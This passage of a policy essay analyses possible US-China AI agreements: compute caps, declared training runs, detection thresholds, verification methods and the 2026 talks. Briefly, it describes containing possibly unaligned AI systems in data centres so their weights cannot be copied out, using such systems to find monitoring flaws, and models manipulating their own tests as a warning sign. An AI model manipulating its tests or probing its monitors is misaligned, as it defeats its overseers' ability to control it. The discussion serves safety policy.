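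Mutual destruction would also hurt China more than the United States. Davidson notes that in 2040 the scenario gives the United States 35% of the world's computing and China 20%. But each country also keeps some computers in storage, beyond its rival's reach. The United States has 80% of these and China 8%, the same shares of computing they had before the deal. After mutual destruction, China's computing would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. China would therefore have a strong reason not to respond if the United States broke the deal, while the United States might be quick to destroy everything if China broke it, and China would know that.

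Davidson suggests that, as computing grows, highly reliable AI systems should be allowed to destroy data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for a human decision. This is close to Buchanan's solution to the punishment dilemma. Automatic destruction would make the threat believable, but it would also make false alarms disastrous. If the chance of a false alarm were 1% each year, the two countries would have about a 10% chance of wrecking their economies by mistake within ten years.

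### More computers or better algorithms

Davidson would rather start by banning new data centres and chip factories, and let capability grow slowly through better algorithms instead. If that deal collapsed, countries would not have a large stock of computers to race with, and building one would take time. Governments could also switch to Plan A later if the ban went badly, whereas switching from Plan A to the ban would require them to destroy valuable data centres.

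Kokotajlo called this "a very reasonable alternative" but listed several reasons for preferring more computing. Governments can destroy a data centre but can't make people forget an algorithm. New kinds of AI are also more likely than larger versions of familiar models to break existing safety methods. Spare computing would let developers adopt safer methods even if they were, say, ten times less efficient.

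If a treaty has to tolerate hidden chips, Davidson's version would make small violations more dangerous than Plan A would, because algorithms leak to covert projects and data centres don't. Plan A makes it harder to gain from hiding chips but easier to gain from openly breaking the deal. It would be the better choice only if the threat to destroy computers were believable, which becomes less likely each year as the economy grows.

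### Public research and private judgement

Publishing all research would directly help a covert project. The plan would let companies study even dangerous techniques as long as they published them, and governments would then decide which to ban. A covert project could still follow the published instructions for the banned ones. The AI Futures Project expects publication to slow the search for new algorithms, because a company can't profit much from a discovery that its rivals receive at once. But companies have given away important discoveries before, including the transformer. One reader says that Romeo Dean, a co-author of the plan, has since conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

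Some readers would keep the research secret from everyone except vetted scientists from both countries. The reply in the AI Futures Project discussion was that the two governments are the most able to run a large covert project, and both would still learn of any breakthrough. Secrecy would therefore do more to hinder small groups than to prevent cheating by the two governments, which is the treaty's main concern. It would also prevent outsiders from checking whether the monitored projects were safe.

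Even public evidence has to reach someone who will act on it. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* praises the plan but argues that its weakest point is conduct rather than technology. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no actual decision procedures. One reader imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a technique that makes its models subtly smarter. In this scenario, other companies copy the technique before an American agency with 200 staff has raised the matter with Indian regulators, and no president wants a crisis over an ambiguous test result. The reader doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two.

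Kokotajlo agrees that the greatest danger is regulators approving something unsafe. He expects publication to help, since outside scientists could study the logs in real time and rival companies would have a reason to report one another. Publication should work well against a single company that breaks the rules, but less well if every company wanted the ceiling raised, because none would then have a reason to argue that it was too high.

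The monitored projects would also be dangerous. For years they would run millions of AI systems at the level of top experts, and the plan doesn't assume that these would be fully aligned. It relies on confining them to guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying their weights out would take decades. A government that wanted to cheat could use these systems to look for flaws in the monitoring, so Davidson would require all models to refuse that work. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan, and says that anyone mainly afraid of mistakes by regulators should prefer a complete shutdown.

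AI 2040 estimates a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it. One reader asked why China's leaders would accept a deal that made their citizens richer but reduced their own power. Another reader answered that those leaders are losing the race and would be in more danger if the United States won it.

Kokotajlo now thinks the scenario should have begun with American regulation and brought in China later. He tentatively suggests requiring leading AI companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training; today each gets roughly half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25–50%, in China as well as the United States, because Chinese developers copy so much American work. A regulator could enforce the 80/20 split by checking only roughly what each data centre was doing.

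## Declaring training runs instead of capping them

A government that refuses any limit on its AI companies might still agree to disclose what they are doing. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026, War on the Rocks) sets out such an agreement between the United States and China. Each state would declare any training run above a set amount of computation before the run began, and would let monitors follow it. The state could then train whatever it liked. Only an undeclared or unmonitored run above the threshold would break the agreement.

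National law in both countries would require AI companies, cloud providers and owners of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter without being detected. A technical secretariat run by both states would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories, and could ask to visit a site if it had evidence of a violation. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

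Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and states must give 60 days' notice. A run of that size on 100,000 H100s takes 29 days, so A would learn of B's new model about three months before it was finished. A could use the time to ask about safety tests or strengthen its defences against cyberattack. It could also start a larger run of its own, in which case the declaration would have sped up the race. Daley's case assumes that surprise is more dangerous than this acceleration.

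### Why a weaker promise may need less certainty

A state that secretly breaks a cap gets a model that nobody else may build. Under Daley's agreement, B could build the same model lawfully, so cheating would gain it only secrecy. If the forbidden model is worth 100 to B, secrecy is worth 10 and getting caught would lose it 30, the detection probability needed to deter B falls from 77% under a cap to 25% under Daley's agreement.

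A also has less to fear from a violation it misses. Under a cap, A could face ruin if it holds back while B secretly trains. Under a declaration rule, A can keep training, so an undeclared run by B deprives A of warning but doesn't necessarily leave it behind. A therefore needs less confidence in B's compliance before it signs.

However, the penalty may shrink along with the gain from cheating. If A's only response is to withdraw, B loses only what the agreement gave it, and an exchange of warnings may not give it much. If B loses 3 rather than 30 when caught, the required detection probability returns to 77%. The parties would then need a penalty from outside the agreement. Daley suggests closer inspection and suspending access to each other's markets.

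Hidden clusters would be as hard to find as before, but fewer developers would have a reason to build one, since a company that wanted a larger model could declare it. The runs that stayed secret would mostly be those whose existence a government wanted to hide, such as military projects, which are the ones A would most want to know about. Daley points out that monitors who discover a run only after someone has trained and copied the model provide information but no warning. He wants chips or data centres to report during training.

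### When the leader would refuse

Daley's proposal requires that both states expect to go on developing AI, that neither expects a small lead to turn into a lasting monopoly, and that the harm from an emergency response to a surprise outweighs the benefit of secrecy. If a large enough lead would be decisive, the leading state would have no reason to give the warnings that the trailing state would welcome.

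In an invented example, A has a 70% chance of winning the race if it trains in secret and 60% if B gets warnings, and winning is worth W. Declarations also spare each state a 20% chance of a panic in which it would lose 30, an expected benefit of 6. Signing lowers A's expected winnings by 0.1 × W, so A signs only if W is below 60. B gains from the warnings and also avoids the panic, so it signs whatever W is. The agreement therefore fails when winning matters most, because A, the leader, won't sign.

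The United States is in that position now. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads its AI talks with China, called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An official who believes that has a reason to keep the timing of American training runs secret.

### Monitoring that reveals too much

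Two states that both want warnings may still fail to agree on how to check them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access a state needs to judge whether its rival is complying can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring reveals enough to judge compliance without exposing too much of the rival's weaknesses. Daley applies this argument to AI.

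The payoffs used for a cap illustrate this. At moderate stakes, A needs a detection probability of 50%. Compliance is worth 0.67 to B and a race is worth 0.33, so B will accept monitoring only if the exposure lowers its payoff by less than about 0.33. That loss is the same whether B complies or cheats, so A still needs a 50% chance of detection. The figures in the table are invented.

| What A may see | Detection probability | Cost to B at a civilian data centre | Cost to B if the military shares the site |
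|---|---|---|---|
| Power use and outside cables | 40% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Also chip inventories and usage records | 60% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Also training code and data | 90% | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The middle row satisfies both states at a civilian data centre, but no row does at the shared site, because anything that would reassure A has a higher cost than B would tolerate. If the prize for cheating were large, A would need 87.5% and B would tolerate a cost of only 0.10, so there would be no solution even at the civilian data centre.

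Under a declaration rule, A may need only 25%, but B gets less from the agreement and will accept less exposure in return. If the agreement is worth 0.10 to B, power meters and cable taps would be enough at the civilian site but would still expose too much at the shared one. So a weaker promise makes agreement easier only if B's exposure falls at least as much as B's benefit.

Declarations themselves reveal sensitive information. If B announces a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that will last 60 days, A can work out that B is using about 49,000 H100-equivalents. If B later announces 60-day runs of 3 × 10²⁶ and 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, A can infer clusters of about 146,000 and 438,000 H100-equivalents, and therefore how fast B is adding chips. Monitors who then check the run might also learn how the chips are connected, where B's bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for national-security work.

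### Separating the evidence from the secrets

Daley's answer is a requirement he calls filterability. B should be able to hand over only the evidence that it is complying, and to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. It should not have to rely on an inspector's promise to ignore what he sees. For example, the secretariat could tell A only that B had made no undeclared run above the threshold, and keep the sizes and dates of smaller runs to itself.

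Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's security studies centre, writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider, without revealing a model's weights or data, that something happened. The hashed network records that Cankaya and colleagues propose work on a similar principle. But proof that B ran the job it declared doesn't show that B ran nothing else, which is what A mostly wants to know.

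Small disclosures also add up. If 50 data centres each give a yes-or-no answer every day, A receives 18,250 answers a year, and may be able to infer from the pattern when B's developers run experiments or how often their chips fail. Daley cites work that measured and reduced such leakage in six narrow verification tasks. He considers it conjecture that filterability could protect a whole monitoring system against a hostile state.

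He also argues that better analysis can make agreement harder. Software that helps A spot a forbidden run also helps A infer other things from the same data, especially once A combines it with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. B has to consider what A may infer from the stored data years later, with better software.

This could happen, but it need not. Suppose that better software raises the detection probability in the top row of the table from 40% to 55%. If B still loses only 0.05 from the exposure in that row, the two states can now agree on the least intrusive kind of monitoring. The improvement prevents agreement only if it also raises B's loss in every adequate row above what B will accept. Daley has no measurements of either effect. Some of the exposure would happen without an agreement, because A's intelligence services will use the same software on satellite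 images, so B should count only what the monitoring adds.

### Doubt as a tactic

Technical evidence can't determine how much uncertainty is acceptable, as the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three inspections or seven showed. Daley takes another example from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A state can muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a large cavity. The method can work, but how well depends on the rock, the construction and the other traces an evader would leave. Opponents of a test ban assumed all of this would be easy and declared the ban unverifiable, while supporters stressed the difficulties and the consequences of getting caught.

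Daley expects similar arguments over how large an undeclared run monitors must be able to detect, and how quickly. He describes a loop in which B restricts access because it fears spying, so A remains uncertain. A's domestic critics then point to the uncertainty and demand more access, which makes B more afraid of spying.

To slow this down, Daley wants both sides to test monitoring methods before they take up negotiating positions. They would agree in advance on what kind of cheating to test against, disclose who paid for the tests and have independent teams repeat them. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later built into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That would be far too long for AI, so he suggests short rounds that might begin as parallel national or unofficial exercises.

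Unofficial work of this kind has started. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published a paper by Chinese and Western researchers in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines how governments could turn broad aims for AI into claims that can be checked, and discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by their names, the first relies on people such as auditors, the second on mathematical or cryptographic evidence, and the third on chips and data centres.

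Shih and colleagues call the approaches complementary, and Coe and Vaynman's trade-off suggests why. Auditors could start soonest but would see the most. A cryptographic proof would reveal the least, but it would cover only the computing that B chose to submit. Devices could cover everything that happens in a data centre, if both states trusted them. None of the three would find a building that B had not declared. Shih and colleagues say the methods differ in maturity and need more research, testing, and discussion with the authorities and industry. Their paper is evidence that researchers on both sides can work on the problem together, but neither government has adopted it.

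### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Official talks are at a much earlier stage. After President Trump visited Beijing in May, China announced a new AI dialogue between the two governments. The United States at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

In September Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling on developers to pace their work on frontier AI. He proposed action inside companies, among companies and governments, and eventually worldwide, including China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon supported him. Later that month, American and Chinese officials discussed AI during economic talks before a summit in Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

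The summit produced the dialogue and the channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They are nearly identical, but the U.S. statement uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither defines "incident". In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

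The channel could still be useful. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on what might happen if one country's AI agents broke into the other's sensitive infrastructure. It is unclear how one government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack. A hotline might help, but governments would use it to report incidents after they happened. Daley's declarations would come before training began, and monitors would check them.

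Bessent set out his expectations for the next exchange on 10 November, saying in a speech that the two sides would share good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He made no commitment to limit AI development, according to World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent afterwards described the unwritten understanding on military decisions. Nobody has announced an exchange of testing methods. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who set up the dialogue, apparently held no follow-up meeting on it in Shenzhen. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI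 To Slow Down*, which relays the South China Morning Post, described the status of the dialogue and the channel as unclear in early December.

### Is trust necessary?

Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two countries can make a deal without trust. She proposes that they agree on warning signs instead of a general speed limit. These signs could include AI systems doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models manipulating their own tests, or a sudden rise in computing use. If the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both countries would slow or pause specified work. Cheating would have to be detectable and have consequences serious enough to make compliance the better choice.

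The inspection game implies that this works only if the probability of detection is above the threshold, and some of her warning signs are easier to detect than others. Monitors could notice a jump in computing by tracking power use, but only someone inside a company could tell how much of its research was done by AI systems.

Wagman also reasons that neither government benefits from losing control of such systems. That is true of the catastrophe itself, but the warning signs would appear earlier, when a government might still think it was about to win and would be tempted to ignore them.

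### Second place and trade pressure

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) claim that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

Recent Chinese statements fit their premise. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, responded to American calls for a slowdown by saying "Development is paramount". He was speaking at a conference, not for the government, so his remark is weak evidence of what Beijing would sign.

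Amodei wants the democracies' lead to be as large as possible while they slow down, the offer Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse. Trump has said he is open to guardrails but does not want them to leave the United States second to China. If neither country will accept second place, a deal that fixes their ranking will fail no matter which is ahead. A declaration rule partly avoids this problem of narrow compliance because it leaves both countries free to compete.

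Trade pressure could be used to get China to sign and later to punish cheating, but its strength is doubtful for both. The obvious threat, to stop selling China chips, would have little effect because Bessent himself reports a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip China is allowed to buy. Washington could also have offered to hold back its November rule on rented chips, which Beijing objected to, in return for a limit on AI. Now it can only offer to relax the rule.

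The threat of tariffs could also deter secret training runs. The two countries have a trade truce until 10 January 2027 and a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Suppose the cuts save China 20% of that, or $6 billion a year, and that China would lose them for ten years if it were caught. With a 30% chance of detection, this $60 billion penalty would deter a secret run worth up to about $26 billion. A government that expected a decisive lead would value the run at far more. Broader tariffs would raise the penalty but would also hurt American buyers. And if they were already in place because of another dispute, they could no longer serve as a threat, as with Iran.

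### Could the United States slow down without a deal?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions whether Washington needs China's agreement. It estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers could not follow American developers closely. Chinese developers do this by learning from the outputs of American models, copying methods that already work and reading published research.

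If the United States halved its pace and China kept its own, China would catch up in about 13 months. But if Chinese progress depends on American progress, China would slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' computing or methods would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding back finished models for longer would probably preserve the lead, but it wouldn't slow capability growth inside the companies. All of this depends on an estimate of how much Chinese developers gain from following American ones, and nobody has tested how fast they would move without an American example.

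Even if the estimate is right, American politicians may not act on it. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and none had a clear answer. She thinks fear of China, often based on misleading claims about its progress, could postpone a slowdown indefinitely. The same fear would make it hard to win support in Washington for Daley's proposal, which requires the leader to believe that its lead is not worth protecting with secrecy.

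Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The modest results of 2026 support his view. NIPP gives a more basic reason: the methods of counting and capping weapons don't suit a general-purpose technology in which countries compete over chips, factories, energy and talent. This objection is stronger against a cap than against a declaration rule, which doesn't restrict any of those things. But declarations would reveal some information about them, which is valuable if countries are competing over them.

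Chan's forecast does not rule out smaller steps. At the same conference as Gao, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute on AI development strategy, proposed that the two countries align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents each must report. They would have to agree on what counts as a reportable event, as they would before declaring training runs. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
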